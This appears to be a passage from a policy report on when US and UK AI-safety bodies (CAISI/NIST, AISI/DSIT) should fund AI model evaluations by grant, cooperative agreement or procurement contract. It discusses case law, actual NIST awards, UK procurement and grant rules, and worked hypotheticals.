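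Money that only covers costs is still a thing of value. A university that spends its whole grant on researchers and computing gets to do research it could not otherwise afford, and if that had no value, ordinary research grants would not qualify as grants. GAO accepted that HUD's fees were a thing of value but found that HUD paid them in return for a service. An official would do better to follow GAO's reasoning and ask what the money is for.

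An intermediary is an organisation that an agency pays to pass money or services on to the people the agency wants to help. The Federal Circuit found that HUD was merely using the housing agencies as intermediaries to reach the true beneficiaries, low-income families. It quoted a 1981 Senate report that treats a contract as the right instrument for an intermediary.

The same Senate report qualifies this by making the choice depend on the government's main purpose in dealing with the intermediary. An agency can give assistance if it mainly wants to help the intermediary do its own public work. Without that qualification, an agency could never use a grant to help an organisation that helps others. GAO's manual on spending law has a similar rule, which the Solicitor General quoted, and the manual cites a 1979 GAO decision, Burgos & Associates. Under that rule, assistance may be proper when a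 programme is meant to support organisations that provide services to others, but an agency needs a contract if the intermediary is not itself in a class eligible for assistance.

According to the Department of Justice, even the housing agencies that won the case agreed that some intermediaries can receive assistance. They argued that the Federal Circuit had not meant to set a blanket rule. This reading fits the Senate report better, though a cautious lawyer would not rely on the agencies' concession alone.

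Suppose CAISI wants more small laboratories to build public benchmarks. It could support a non-profit that already finds such laboratories, trains them and chooses which to fund. The non-profit would be an intermediary, but CAISI would be supporting the non-profit's own work. If CAISI instead chose the laboratories itself and paid the non-profit a fee for each payment it processed, CAISI would be buying an administrative service.

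### How far courts defer to the agency

The Solicitor General also argued that the Federal Circuit should have accepted HUD's view of its own purpose unless that view was unreasonable. Congress had expected agencies to have some flexibility, OMB had described the choice of instrument as a policy decision, and under the Tucker Act courts review procurement decisions by the deferential standard of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In 1985 the appeals court in Washington had treated an agency's "principal purpose" under a different law as largely a question of fact. But the Solicitor General conceded that no appeals court seemed to have analysed which standard applies to reviewing an agency's purpose under the FGCAA.

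The Federal Circuit treated the type of agreement as a question of law and decided it afresh. HUD might have lost even if the court had deferred to it, because GAO recognizes that agencies have considerable discretion and still found HUD's choice unreasonable.

The Federal Circuit gave HUD's stated purpose little weight, although the court is not known for being hard on the government. Critics quoted in *2014 Government Contract Decisions* (2015), a law review survey, complain of a pro-agency bias, and the procurement scholar Ralph Nash describes the court's "strong deference toward the government".

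In June 2024 the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and ended Chevron deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. This should have little effect on the choice between a grant and a contract, because the Federal Circuit did not apply Chevron to that choice in the housing case. The Solicitor General did not ask for Chevron deference either. The government wanted deference to HUD's factual and policy judgments, which *Loper Bright* still allows under the APA.

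The end of Chevron deference matters more to whether an agency has authority to give assistance at all. If an official argued that NIST's AI statute covers judging one company's model, a court would now decide for itself whether that is the best reading of the statute.

### Cases that came out differently

Two years after the housing decision, the Federal Circuit upheld a set of cooperative agreements in *Hymas v. United States* (Judge Wallach, 2016). Under these agreements, the Fish and Wildlife Service let farmers grow crops on wildlife refuges. The farmers usually kept 75% of the crop and left the rest for birds and other animals. Neither side paid the other, but the Service advised the farmers on which crops to plant, how to farm them and what pesticides to use.

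The Service passed over Jay Hymas, a farmer, in favour of people who had farmed the refuges before. He argued that it was buying farming services without a proper competition. The trial judge agreed and, relying on the housing case, called the farmers intermediaries who fed the birds for the government. The Federal Circuit disagreed, finding that the Service had authority to make cooperative agreements and had classified these agreements correctly. Its finding on authority relied partly on Chevron deference and partly on a separate statute that it considered clear without Chevron. It reviewed the classification without deference.

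The two cases are hard to reconcile on the facts alone. In her *Hymas v. United States* dissent, Judge Stoll reasoned that the Service, like HUD, had used others to carry out its own mission. One difference may lie in the statutes. Congress had long authorized the Service to manage refuge land through "cooperative agreements", whereas HUD used that label for arrangements that its statute called contracts. NIST should not rely heavily on this difference, because its statute merely lists cooperative agreements alongside contracts and grants.

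*Hymas* also narrowed the power of the Court of Federal Claims to hear these cases. In a 2012 case brought by 360Training.com, an online training company, the court had ruled that an agency could be conducting a procurement even while using a cooperative agreement, so it would hear the company's claim that the agency had chosen the wrong instrument. After *Hymas*, a rival can still ask the court to decide whether the agency chose the right instrument, but if the agreement really is assistance, the case ends. FindLaw's *Hymas v. US* (2016) summarises the ruling as holding that cooperative agreements are not subject to review under the Tucker Act.

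A losing applicant may still have a claim in federal district court that the agency broke the APA. Hymas also made this claim, but the district court dismissed it as moot because the Service had adopted a new policy in 2017, according to Kellogg Hansen's *Hymas Opening Brief* (2024). An agency that calls an award a cooperative agreement still may not choose recipients arbitrarily, though a challenge may take years and end without a ruling on what the agency did.

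### The record to make before an award

Judges in these cases mostly look at the documents the agency had when it acted, so the official should write down the reasons for choosing assistance before publishing a funding notice. HUD stated a public purpose in its 2012 notice, but years of earlier documents weakened its case because they described a department short of staff and looking for outside contractors.

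A useful memo would start with the law that authorises the support and explain how the project fits it. It would then identify who proposed the work, what the recipient wants to achieve, who can use the results and what the recipient may publish. If CAISI expects to use the results in its own assessments, the memo should disclose this and explain why that use is secondary. Omitting it would look worse if a rival later found an email discussing the planned use. In the housing case, the judge allowed the parties to add to the record a HUD employee's 2007 email about why the department signed contracts with owners.

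The memo should explain what CAISI would do if nobody applied. HUD had said it would do the work itself, and GAO counted that against HUD. If CAISI would assign its own engineers to test the same models by the same date, it probably needs the service. If the study would not happen at all, the case for a grant is stronger, although CAISI can also buy things its staff could never produce.

For the university that wants to learn why the water-company exercise gives different results in different laboratories, the official could record that the university proposed the question, that section 278h-1 authorises research on measurement, and that any laboratory will be able to read the findings and reuse the method. The memo could add that no pending CAISI decision depends on the study. A judge can check these facts against the proposal and the award.

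The official should check that budget requests, staffing plans and earlier agreements with the same evaluator match the memo, and should not score applicants by their "best value" to CAISI if the aim is to support their research. HUD's agreements also set performance standards with bonuses and penalties. These terms make an agreement look like a purchase when they accompany a detailed list of services, though they do not prove it is one. In the State Department case, according to Wiley Rein, GAO treated the frequent references to a grants officer and the absence of standard contract clauses as signs that the award was assistance. Details like these help only when the project itself is support. If an honest memo still seems to describe a purchase, the official should use a contract.

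### What happens if the agency loses

An agency that sees its mistake can fix it before GAO rules, as HUD tried to do in 2011. It might withdraw the notice and start a procurement, or redesign the project so that it really is support, since changing only the label would invite another protest.

If GAO sustains a protest, it usually recommends a remedy such as cancelling the notice and running a proper competition. In the housing case, it also recommended that HUD pay the protesters' protest costs, and gave them 60 days to submit their claims. GAO cannot force an agency to comply, but HUD's refusal led directly to a lawsuit.

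The Court of Federal Claims can issue an injunction and award a rival the cost of preparing its bid, but not the profit it hoped to make. In *Hymas*, the trial judge barred the Service from making new farming agreements at the two refuges until it followed procurement law. According to Wallach, the judge also ordered the Service to end six multi-year agreements after the 2014 farming season, which would have let the farmers harvest that year's crop. The Federal Circuit later overturned the ruling. A court might similarly give an evaluator halfway through a two-year study some time before its award ends, but this is not guaranteed. Before hiring anyone, the evaluator should ask whether CAISI has received a protest and what would happen to the evaluator's staff costs if a court ended the award.

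## Sorting US evaluation projects into purchases and support

NIST has paid for AI evaluation both by contract and by grant, so an official at CAISI can compare a new project with past awards. Press releases rarely show which instrument an agency used, but public spending records do. A contract record has one code for the supplier's industry and another for the type of product or service. A grant or cooperative agreement has an Assistance Listing number instead, which identifies the funding programme. A competitor considering a protest can look up the same records.

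### What NIST bought

On 14 August 2025, NIST made agreements with Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science to develop tests of what frontier models can do in chemistry and biology. The award notice, NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), gives a total ceiling of $3 million for a first year and up to four one-year extensions.

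NIST used basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for orders that an agency may place later. Each agreement describes the services, the pricing method and the clauses that will apply. Under *16.703 Basic ordering agreements* (2026) in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, such an agreement "is not a contract"; the agency makes a contract only when it places an order. Before each order, the regulation requires the contracting officer to obtain competition and any approvals that the order would need if it stood alone. SecureBio's agreement, signed in August, therefore did not guarantee it any work. SecureBio received its first order, worth about $332,000, on 17 October, according to Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA*.

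CAISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, was testing frontier models before their release. In April, NIST had written that the government had "a requirement to provide or develop resources" for this work "on an as needed basis". Because the resources were to meet the agency's own needs, the main purpose was to help the government test models. The public also stood to gain something, since NIST wanted its tests to reflect the best available science and to coordinate with others in the field.

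NIST treated the work as a commercial service that companies already sell. Signature Science (2025) had offered advice on AI safety since 2023. Its scientists act as attackers to find weaknesses in a model and run laboratory studies of whether a novice can do expert work with a model's help. An agency that orders such services for its own testing is making an ordinary purchase, though a firm that sells them can still get a grant for its own research.

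In September 2025 NIST ordered tests of AI models' hacking ability from Analygence, a small business. The order was for up to $2,095,338 over one year, according to HigherGov's *1333ND24DNB770002-1333ND25FNB100145* (2025), a company's copy of the federal award record. NIST placed it under an existing $125 million arrangement with small businesses for cybersecurity support, described by OrangeSlices, a procurement news site. Two firms bid. The order's title, "Development of evaluation tasks for assessing cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models", could also describe a university research project, so an auditor could not tell from the title alone which instrument NIST had used.

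NIST pays Analygence for hours worked, not a fixed price for finished tasks. It is still buying a service, because it is hiring people to work on its own tests. Researchers with a grant don't promise a finished product either, so the lack of such a promise doesn't make this agreement a grant. A fixed price wouldn't make an agreement a contract, since the current rules also allow some fixed-amount grants.

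The clearest purchase is one that NIST began planning in February 2026. CAISI evaluates open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it needs a great deal of computing power to run them. In *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), NIST asked which companies could host such models for it. This was only market research, though NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June. CAISI wanted the host to have each new model running within a few business days of its release, check that the model was set up properly, and keep no data from the tests. In an updated notice, NIST also restricted all storage and processing to the United States.

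CAISI would use this service itself every time it tested a model. If it later gave a university free time on the service for an independent study, it would be making two separate transactions, buying the computing from the host by contract and giving some of it to the university as support. The contract with the host would not by itself authorise the gift.

### The MITRE centres

In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two centres run by the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. One would help American manufacturers use AI, and the other would protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST called the arrangement an award, an investment, an agreement and a partnership, but did not name the legal instrument. CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* quotes a MITRE director promising "a true collaboration" with NIST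 and industry. A reader could easily take the arrangement for a cooperative agreement.

The record for the infrastructure centre shows a purchase. HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770170* (2025) lists a one-year delivery order for $9,885,000, under which NIST pays MITRE's costs plus a fixed fee. NIST placed the order under MITRE's contract to run a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), which does long-term work for a government sponsor. MITRE won that contract in 2014 in a competition with three bids, according to HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010*. NIST renewed it for five years in October 2024, as MITRE (2024) announced.

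The evidence for the manufacturing centre is less direct. Starbridge, a company that tracks government purchasing, lists a NIST order called "AI Manufacturing Productivity Cybersecurity Support Services" that took effect on 11 September 2025. It separately lists a purchase order that NIST issued to MITRE on the same day. The infrastructure order accounts for only about half of the $20 million. The manufacturing centre is therefore very probably a purchase too, although an auditor should confirm this from the order itself.

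NIST might have been able to justify funding the MITRE centres as support, because they are meant to help American industry. According to NIST, the manufacturing centre had started a project by August 2026 to increase drone production tenfold in two years. The other centre was to develop AI agents that detect and repair cyber intrusions at places such as power grids and water plants. But the FGCAA lets an agency use a contract even where it could have given support, and NIST already had a contract with MITRE from which it could order. Most of this work also involves developing new tools, not evaluating AI. An official who wants to fund a testing centre by cooperative agreement therefore can't use the MITRE centres as a precedent.

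### What NIST supported

In September 2024 NIST awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a centre on testing and evaluating modern AI. Carnegie Mellon called the money a grant, and the award record, HigherGov's *60NANB24D231*, lists it as a two-year "project grant" from October 2024. The researchers planned to classify the threats to large language models, develop more realistic measures of how well models withstand attacks, and build a set of attacks for testing new models. The listed beneficiaries were government, industry, universities and the general public.

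The project was general research, and an AI company could use the resulting methods as easily as NIST could. This favours treating it as support, although NIST clearly expected to benefit. NIST's director at the time, Laurie Locascio, said the centre would "expand NIST's knowledge base", and the university said it would support NIST's own AI Innovation Lab. The set of attacks comes closest to a product. If NIST had specified each attack and kept the set to itself, it would have been buying that part of the work.

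The centre's full name includes the words "Cooperative Research Center", but the award is a grant, not a cooperative agreement. HigherGov (2024) distinguishes between the two, listing another $6 million NIST award, made through a funding call for a "Standardization Center of Excellence", as a cooperative agreement under the same Assistance Listing as Carnegie Mellon's grant. A centre's name therefore does not show how closely NIST expected to be involved. An auditor would need the award terms to see whether NIST's scientists were to take part in the research or only follow its progress.

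Carnegie Mellon's money came from NIST's Measurement Science and Engineering programme. The programme's latest funding notice, *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2026), offered grants and cooperative agreements for research in AI and many other fields. NIST expected to make about 300 awards and took applications on a rolling basis until 15 September 2026. Universities, non-profits, companies and foreign governments could apply, and they did not have to contribute their own money. A commercial testing firm could therefore get a NIST grant if its project was research of public value.

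The programme also makes much smaller awards. NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs FY24 Financial Assistance Awards* lists $45,000 for Drexel University to create standard datasets and benchmarks for detecting synthetic media, and $34,192 for the University at Buffalo to study what it had learned from running a deepfake detection tool. CAISI buys datasets and benchmarks from contractors too, so the type of output does not determine whether the government uses a grant or a contract.

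An official has to decide whether a project is a purchase or support before filling in a funding notice. A NIST (2026) template for noncompetitive notices offers a grant, a cooperative agreement or an "other transaction agreement", but not a procurement contract. NIST has planned to use an other transaction agreement for an institute in its Manufacturing USA network.

### A private test of an unreleased model

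Suppose a developer lets CAISI examine a model two months before release. CAISI offers an evaluator $400,000 to test whether the model could help someone plan a chemical attack, and only CAISI will see the report. The government gets the principal benefit, so CAISI must buy the evaluation by contract.

CAISI would need a contract even if a non-profit or a university ran this test. NIST made ordering agreements with Battelle and SecureBio, which are both non-profits. CAISI would also still need a contract if it let the developer read the report and fix the model, or if it published a short summary after the release. The developer and the public would then benefit, but CAISI would still be paying mainly for an answer to its own question.

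Because the test is about chemistry, CAISI might be able to order it under one of the agreements from August 2025. It would need to check that the agreement was still in force, covered the test and had at least $400,000 left under its ceiling. It would also have to open the order to competition.

To turn this project into support, CAISI would have to give up most of what it wants. The evaluator would choose the models and the questions and could publish whatever it found. CAISI would probably get its answer too late, if at all.

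### A university's new method

Suppose a university asks for $400,000 to study whether a model's results on tasks that take a person an hour predict its results on tasks that take a week. Week-long tests are expensive, so a good method would save evaluators a lot of money. The university will publish the method, the code and the data.

CAISI would probably use the method, but so would AI companies and other laboratories. The project's principal purpose is therefore support. NIST's AI statute authorises measurement research, which gives CAISI the legal authority it needs. CAISI's staff will read progress reports and perhaps visit once, which isn't substantial involvement, so the right instrument is a grant.

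The researchers will need to try their method on some real models, which they should choose to suit the study, for example by including models of very different ability. If CAISI asks them to add an unreleased model and send it the results privately, part of the grant pays for the kind of test that CAISI should buy. CAISI could buy that test separately and leave the study unchanged.

Before it makes the grant, CAISI should accept that the method may fail. If officials would feel cheated by a negative result, they probably wanted to buy a working tool.

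### The same study with agency scientists

Suppose the university proposes the same study, but two CAISI scientists will run the models on government computers while the university's team designs the tasks, and the two groups will decide together each month what to try next. The purpose and legal authority are unchanged, but CAISI now expects substantial involvement, so it should use a cooperative agreement.

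The $400,000 covers only the university's costs. CAISI also has to pay its own scientists and provide the computing, so the study costs the government more than it would under a grant. If two scientists each spend half a year on it, CAISI loses a year of one scientist's time that it could have spent on its own assessments. The official should count the staff time and computing when comparing the proposal with others.

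The Measurement Science and Engineering notice covers "a recipient's portion of collaborative research", so it allows NIST to do one part of a project and a university another. A grant may be enough if the two teams work independently and compare results at the end. A cooperative agreement fits better if the university can't continue until CAISI's scientists finish an experiment, or if both teams have to agree on the next step.

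Six months into the study, a developer may release a model that worries the White House. CAISI's scientists might want the university to stop its research and test that model instead. They can suggest this change as colleagues, and the university may agree if the model is useful for the study. But if CAISI insists on the change to brief the White House, it is using the university as a contractor.

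### A private question set and a public paper

Suppose CAISI has $2 million for a public paper and a set of 800 chemistry questions that only CAISI will use. If it puts both in one agreement, most of the money will go to the questions, which serve CAISI's own assessments. The agreement's principal purpose is then a purchase, so CAISI needs a contract, however good the paper is.

CAISI could instead divide the project. It would start by listing each piece of work, with its cost and its main user:

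| Work | Cost | Main user | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 800 private questions | $1.2 million | CAISI | Contract |
| Expert review of those questions | $300,000 | CAISI | Contract |
| Human baseline on those questions | $200,000 | CAISI | Contract |
| Public study of how leaked questions affect scores | $300,000 | Any evaluator | Grant |

The contract would be worth $1.7 million and the grant $300,000. The human baseline belongs in the contract because CAISI needs it to interpret its own scores. A grant can fund the public study because leaked questions are a problem for every evaluator.

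Next, the official should imagine cancelling the contract. If the researchers could still do their study, for instance by using public questions and deliberately training small models on some of them, the study is a separate project. If they would have nothing left to write about, as with a paper that only explains how the team wrote the 800 questions and how various models scored on them, the paper is part of the purchase.

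CAISI also has to keep the costs of the purchase separate from those of the grant. Suppose a chemist spends half of each week checking the private questions and half on the public study. The university may charge only the half spent on the study to the grant. If it charged the chemist's whole salary, the grant would be paying for part of the purchase, and an auditor could find this in the time records.

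Each award needs its own competition, or its own legal reason for going without one. The same university may win both, but CAISI should not promise it the grant in return for a lower price on the contract, or make the grant depend on delivery of the questions. Either condition would rejoin the study and the purchase that the official had tried to separate.

Splitting a project is not always worthwhile. If the paper would cost only $30,000, CAISI could reasonably include it in the contract and let the contractor publish it. The FGCAA allows this, and using one agreement saves both sides a second application and a second set of accounts.

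If CAISI does not need exclusive use of the questions, the university could keep them secret to prevent leaks, run them on any developer's model and publish the scores. CAISI would learn the results along with everyone else. The whole $2 million might then qualify as support, because the secrecy would protect a public test.

### Money for a non-profit to pass on

Suppose CAISI wants to give a non-profit $5 million, half of CAISI's maximum appropriation for fiscal 2026, to pass on to small evaluators. Because the non-profit would be an intermediary, the choice of instrument depends on whether CAISI is paying for the non-profit's work or the evaluators' work.

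In one version, the non-profit already runs a programme for new testing groups. It plans to make twenty awards of $200,000 and use the remaining $1 million to select, train and supervise the recipients, who will build public benchmarks and publish research on measurement. CAISI is supporting work that the non-profit had chosen to do, and NIST's AI statute covers the research. A grant is suitable if the non-profit runs the programme alone, but CAISI should use a cooperative agreement if its staff will help choose the recipients and review each stage of their work.

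The official should check the legal authority for all of the $5 million. NIST can support research and the development of best practices, but that authority does not clearly cover rent for any small firm that describes itself as an AI evaluator. The non-profit's plan should therefore tie each award to a piece of research or a public benchmark.

In another version, CAISI has already chosen the twenty evaluators. The non-profit will only sign the agreements and send the money, for a fee of $10,000 per evaluator. CAISI is paying the non-profit $200,000 in total for an administrative service, so it needs a contract for that part. It must classify the other $4.8 million by what the evaluators will do with it. If they will build public benchmarks of their own design, that money may still be support.

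If CAISI also wants the twenty evaluators to write private tests for its own assessments, it is buying those tests. Sending the money through a non-profit does not make them a public good. A rival could still protest CAISI's agreement with the non-profit, even though GAO does not hear protests over purchases that the non-profit makes with assistance money.

The non-profit has a similar choice to make when it spends the money. In its policy on subawards, the Environmental Protection Agency (2012) distinguishes subrecipients, which carry out part of the funded public purpose, from contractors. A subrecipient can recover its actual costs but not make a profit, and it must follow the same federal requirements as the organisation that passes on the money. Under that approach, a small group building a public benchmark would be a subrecipient, while a cloud company selling computing to the non-profit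 at its usual price would be a contractor. Small evaluators should find out which they are before they set a price, since one that expects a 10% profit may not be allowed to keep it.

### Signs of a disguised purchase

A disguised purchase is a grant or cooperative agreement whose main purpose is to get something for the agency. The official responsible may not have meant to hide anything. For example, an official might need a test quickly, know a university that could write it, and use the grant form because it was the first one they found.

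The strongest sign of a purchase is that the results will inform one official decision. Suppose CAISI makes a grant in January for a study of a new model, asks for the findings by 1 March and has a White House meeting about that model on 5 March. It evidently wants the findings for the meeting. The sign is much weaker when the decision comes later and nobody had planned it. Officials may use any published research, and a minister or senator citing a university's paper two years later does not turn the grant that funded it into a purchase.

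Acceptance testing is also strong evidence of a purchase. The agency checks each item against a specification and can reject it, refuse to pay or demand a replacement. A buyer needs that power, but it makes little sense in a grant for research that may fail. If a draft award says that the university must replace any question CAISI dislikes at no extra cost, the award is probably a purchase. Commenting on a draft or checking that the data files open doesn't point to a purchase in the same way, because an agency that gives research money may also want to know that the recipient has done the research.

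Tasks set by the agency are harder to judge. Every funding notice names some topics, but an invitation to research chemical risks leaves applicants plenty of freedom, while a list of 200 questions on twelve named chemicals leaves them almost none. But detail alone doesn't prove that an agency wrote the list. Carnegie Mellon's award record describes several specific outputs, including the set of attacks, but presents them as "proposed work". An auditor should compare the application with the final award to see who added what. In a cooperative agreement, CAISI may also help choose the tasks because its scientists are sharing the research.

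Private deliverables are strong evidence of a purchase when only the agency may use them. If a company writes hacking tests under a grant that forbids it to use them for anyone else, CAISI has obtained something close to its own product. Secrecy by itself is weak evidence, because evaluators have other reasons for it. They may withhold questions to keep them out of training data, delay a report for a month while a developer fixes a flaw, or leave out details that would help someone make a weapon. The official should ask who can benefit from the work while it stays secret. A hidden test may still help the whole field if its scores are published, but if the scores are hidden too, it helps mainly the agency that receives them.

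A fee above the evaluator's costs also suggests a purchase, as in NIST's order for the MITRE infrastructure centre. It is not conclusive, because an official still has to ask what the agency is paying for. The absence of a fee is even weaker evidence of support, since NIST could buy a test from a university that does contract work at cost.

Several other features are weak evidence of a purchase on their own. NIST's programme accepts companies, so a for-profit recipient does not show that a project is a purchase. Testing a named model does not show it either, since researchers often need real models to try out a method. Deadlines and progress reports are common in both grants and contracts. The agency's own interest in the results is even weaker evidence, since almost every grant benefits the agency too.

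These signs matter more in combination. Suppose CAISI offers a security company a $500,000 cooperative agreement for "research into cyber risks". The plan lists sixty tasks that CAISI chose, and CAISI may reject any of them. The company can't share the tasks, and the results will go to a federal task force about to decide whether agencies may use a particular model. The secrecy or the task list alone could have an innocent explanation, but together with the right to reject tasks and the pending decision, they show that CAISI is buying a test. Deleting the right to reject tasks would make the agreement look more like research, but CAISI would still need all sixty tasks for the decision.

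## Choosing the instrument under UK law

The UK has no single statute like the FGCAA that determines which instrument a department must use, so an official at AISI must apply two sets of rules. Procurement law determines which contracts a public body must open to competition, and the government's own grant rules describe the payments a department can make as grants. Both distinguish buying a service from supporting someone else's work, much as US law does.

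### What counts as a public contract

The *Procurement Act 2023*, which contains the procurement rules, came into force on 24 February 2025 and replaced the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, according to Worcestershire County Council's *The Procurement Act 2023 for Public Contracts*. Section 3 defines a public contract as one for the supply of goods, services or works to a public authority "for pecuniary interest". The contract must also reach a value threshold and not be exempt under the Act. For services that central government buys, the threshold has been roughly £135,000 including VAT since January 2026, so the £64,000 review of AISI's risk assessment methods would fall below it.

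"Pecuniary interest", a phrase the UK kept from EU law, means roughly that the supplier does the work for payment. According to the UK Government's *Guidance on Covered Procurement*, ministers wanted the phrase to cover "contracts made with profit in mind" and to leave out "purely compensatory or supportive arrangements, such as grants".

A non-profit can still be covered by the Act, despite the guidance's remark about profit. Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research group, has sold evaluation work to DSIT under contract. A charity that accepts £200,000 to test a model and report to AISI is supplying a service for payment, even if it spends the full amount on the work. The courts would apply the words of the Act and are not bound by the guidance.

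Unlike a grant, a public contract requires DSIT to run a competition, place an order under an existing purchasing arrangement, or find a ground in the Act for awarding the contract directly.

The Act has no equivalent of the FGCAA's principal purpose test. The two laws usually lead to the same result, but they may differ when a large research project includes a small purchase. Suppose a university wants £400,000 to study how leaked questions affect test scores and publish the results, and AISI adds a £150,000 private test of one unreleased model. A US official could at least argue that the main purpose of the whole agreement is still to support research. A UK official would find it harder to ignore the private test, because the university would be supplying it to AISI for payment. AISI can avoid the problem by buying the test separately.

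### The rules for grants

*Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook on spending, says departments fund by grant "as a matter of policy, not in return for services". Departments must also follow a common standard for grants, *Government Functional Standard GovS 015* (2021), under which a grant furthers government policy but does not otherwise give the funder "a direct economic benefit".

Those words allow AISI to learn something from the research it funds. The same standard lists research and "informing public policy" among the proper uses of a grant. Gowling WLG, a law firm, gives examples of benefits that point to a contract, including intellectual property, direct access to specialists, and services the authority would usually provide itself. AISI tests frontier models itself, so a company that runs one of those tests for it is providing the last of these benefits.

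The UK Government's *Guidance for General Grants* lists ten detailed requirements under the standard. Departments must either follow them or explain in writing why they have not. Grants of more than £100,000 need a formal approval process, and all grants need a written agreement that defines which costs the money can cover.

An official also has to justify the choice of instrument before asking for approval of the money. According to the UK Government's *Business Case Development*, a department should compare contracts, grants and other options in its first outline of the project, choose one in the next version, and record its reasons. A memo recording this comparison is a sensible precaution in the US, but it is part of the normal paperwork in the UK, so an auditor can fault a department for leaving it out.

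Under the UK Government's *Competition for Funding*, departments should normally make applicants compete for grants and advertise the funding on Find a Grant, a public website. A direct award needs strong justification and approval at the right level. The competition is still looser than a procurement, and the department can choose from very different proposals without writing a specification for any of them.

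### The power to pay for research

*Managing Public Money* normally requires a specific law to authorise each grant programme, though a temporary scheme can sometimes rely on Parliament's annual approval of spending. For AISI's research grants, that law is the Science and Technology Act 1965. DSIT cites section 5 of the Act in its standard agreement for the Alignment Project, AISI's research programme on making AI systems behave as people intend.

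Section 5 allows the Secretary of State, with the Treasury's consent, to pay for "carrying on or supporting scientific research", spreading the results and putting them to practical use. The payment can be a grant or a loan. The Secretary of State can attach conditions, demand the money back if the recipient breaks them, and charge interest on late repayments.

This power is broader than NIST's authority to support work on AI, because it covers scientific research in general rather than a list of topics. It clearly covers a study of how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. It less clearly covers paying a small testing firm's rent or having someone apply a finished test to one company's product. AISI can still buy that testing, since a UK minister does not need a special statute for each ordinary purchase.

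### What the recipient has promised

If DSIT orders 200 tasks under a contract and receives 120, it can sue for its loss. According to Gowling WLG, an authority that funds a project by grant has no remedy if the project fails to achieve its objective.

AISI's grants use DSIT's standard agreement, which is legally binding, lists deliverables for each instalment, and allows payment only after the recipient has carried out the funded activities. An official therefore cannot tell a grant from a contract by checking whether the agreement is binding or mentions deliverables. It is more useful to ask what happens when the researchers work honestly and get a disappointing result.

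Suppose AISI gives a university £120,000 to study whether one AI model can catch another sabotaging computer code. The team reports that the monitoring model misses most of the sabotage. The university keeps the money because it has done the study it promised. Now suppose AISI instead buys a monitor from a company for £120,000, and the contract requires it to catch at least 90% of the sabotage in AISI's own tests. If the monitor catches only 30%, AISI can refuse to pay.

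Repayment rules also help to distinguish a grant from a contract. A department usually recovers grant money that the recipient misuses or does not spend. If the university spends only £100,000 of its £120,000 grant, it returns the other £20,000 to DSIT, whereas a company that agreed a fixed price of £120,000 and did the work for £100,000 keeps the difference. A clause requiring a refund if the findings were not useful enough would suggest a purchase. *Managing Public Money* is lenient on this point for research, where "the successful conclusion of the research might be adequate return".

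This evidence is weaker when a contract pays the supplier's actual costs, because unspent money stays with the department under either instrument. The official would have to rely more on who benefits and whose project it is. The Scottish Government's *Grant funding and procured goods and services contracts* describes a grant as a contribution to "a project carried out by an external organisation". If a university had planned to compare results from the water-company exercise across several laboratories before AISI offered any money, the university has a project that AISI can contribute to. If the university hadn't thought of running the exercise until AISI asked for it, the project is probably AISI's own.

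Skills Development Scotland, a public body that funds training, tells its staff to count the conditions it would impose that the recipient would not otherwise meet. Several such conditions can be enough alone to suggest a contract. It also warns against adding up the answers that favour a grant and those that favour a contract, because one answer can outweigh the rest. This seems right for evaluation work, where a single clause giving AISI exclusive use of the tasks matters more than several pages on progress reports.

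A department may start with a grant and later find that it needs more control. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, gives the example of a local health body that funds charities to provide a service. After a safety incident at a similar service elsewhere, the health body realises that it carries much of the risk but has little power to enforce safety conditions, so it holds an open competition and signs a contract. AISI could be in the same position if it gave a grant for public research on biological risks and the researchers began writing questions that might help someone make a weapon. A contract would make it easier to enforce strict security rules with penalties.

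### Research contracts that escape the competition rules

Schedule 2 of the *Procurement Act 2023* exempts some research and development contracts from the main procurement rules. If an evaluation qualifies, DSIT can have an enforceable contract without running the competition that the Act would otherwise require. This can remove the temptation for officials to disguise a purchase as a grant.

The exemption covers research for new knowledge, whether or not the researchers have a use in mind. It also covers development that uses existing knowledge to create or substantially improve a product, process, system or service, as well as making and testing prototypes. The authority must intend the services to benefit the public, and the contract cannot include goods or building works. A contract to study new testing methods would therefore lose the exemption if the supplier also had to provide AISI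 with servers.

The proposal to find out whether a model's results on one-hour tasks predict its results on week-long ones is for research with a particular objective, and if the method were published, every evaluator could use it. AISI could commission the work under an exempt contract that specifies the experiments and requires a finished report. Those terms would not fit easily in a grant.

Running an established set of chemistry questions on a new model is much harder to call research. It yields information about the model, but a routine brake check also yields information about a car, and that is not research. The exemption covers research and development services, and the evaluator is not developing the model, so the argument that evaluating an unreleased model counts as testing a prototype looks weak.

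Creating new tasks falls between these cases. Inventing a way to measure whether an AI agent can run a long cyberattack on its own is probably research or development, but writing another 300 questions to a pattern that already works may be only skilled writing.

The public benefit condition is hard to apply because AISI can say that everything it does protects the public. If that were enough, the condition would exclude almost nothing AISI buys. The UK Government's *Guidance* on exempted contracts gives the example of research to develop technology for the whole market, "for which the authority itself has no requirements". The Act is broader than this example, since it does not prevent the authority from also using the results.

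The old regulations applied to a research contract only if the authority alone received the benefits, for use in its own affairs, and paid the whole cost. The government says that the new Act maintains the earlier exemptions, so a study that AISI uses and also publishes should be exempt. A question set that AISI pays for in full and keeps secret is unlikely to be exempt. AISI could improve its case by letting other laboratories use the questions or by publishing the scores.

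An official cannot bring ordinary testing into the exemption by adding some research to it. Suppose a contract includes £900,000 of routine model testing and £300,000 of research into better tests. The testing is the main purpose, and if AISI could reasonably buy it separately, the whole contract loses the exemption. In deciding what is reasonable, AISI can consider the cost and practical difficulty of running two contracts. It would have a better argument for a single contract if the researchers needed to watch each test as it ran than if the two teams worked separately.

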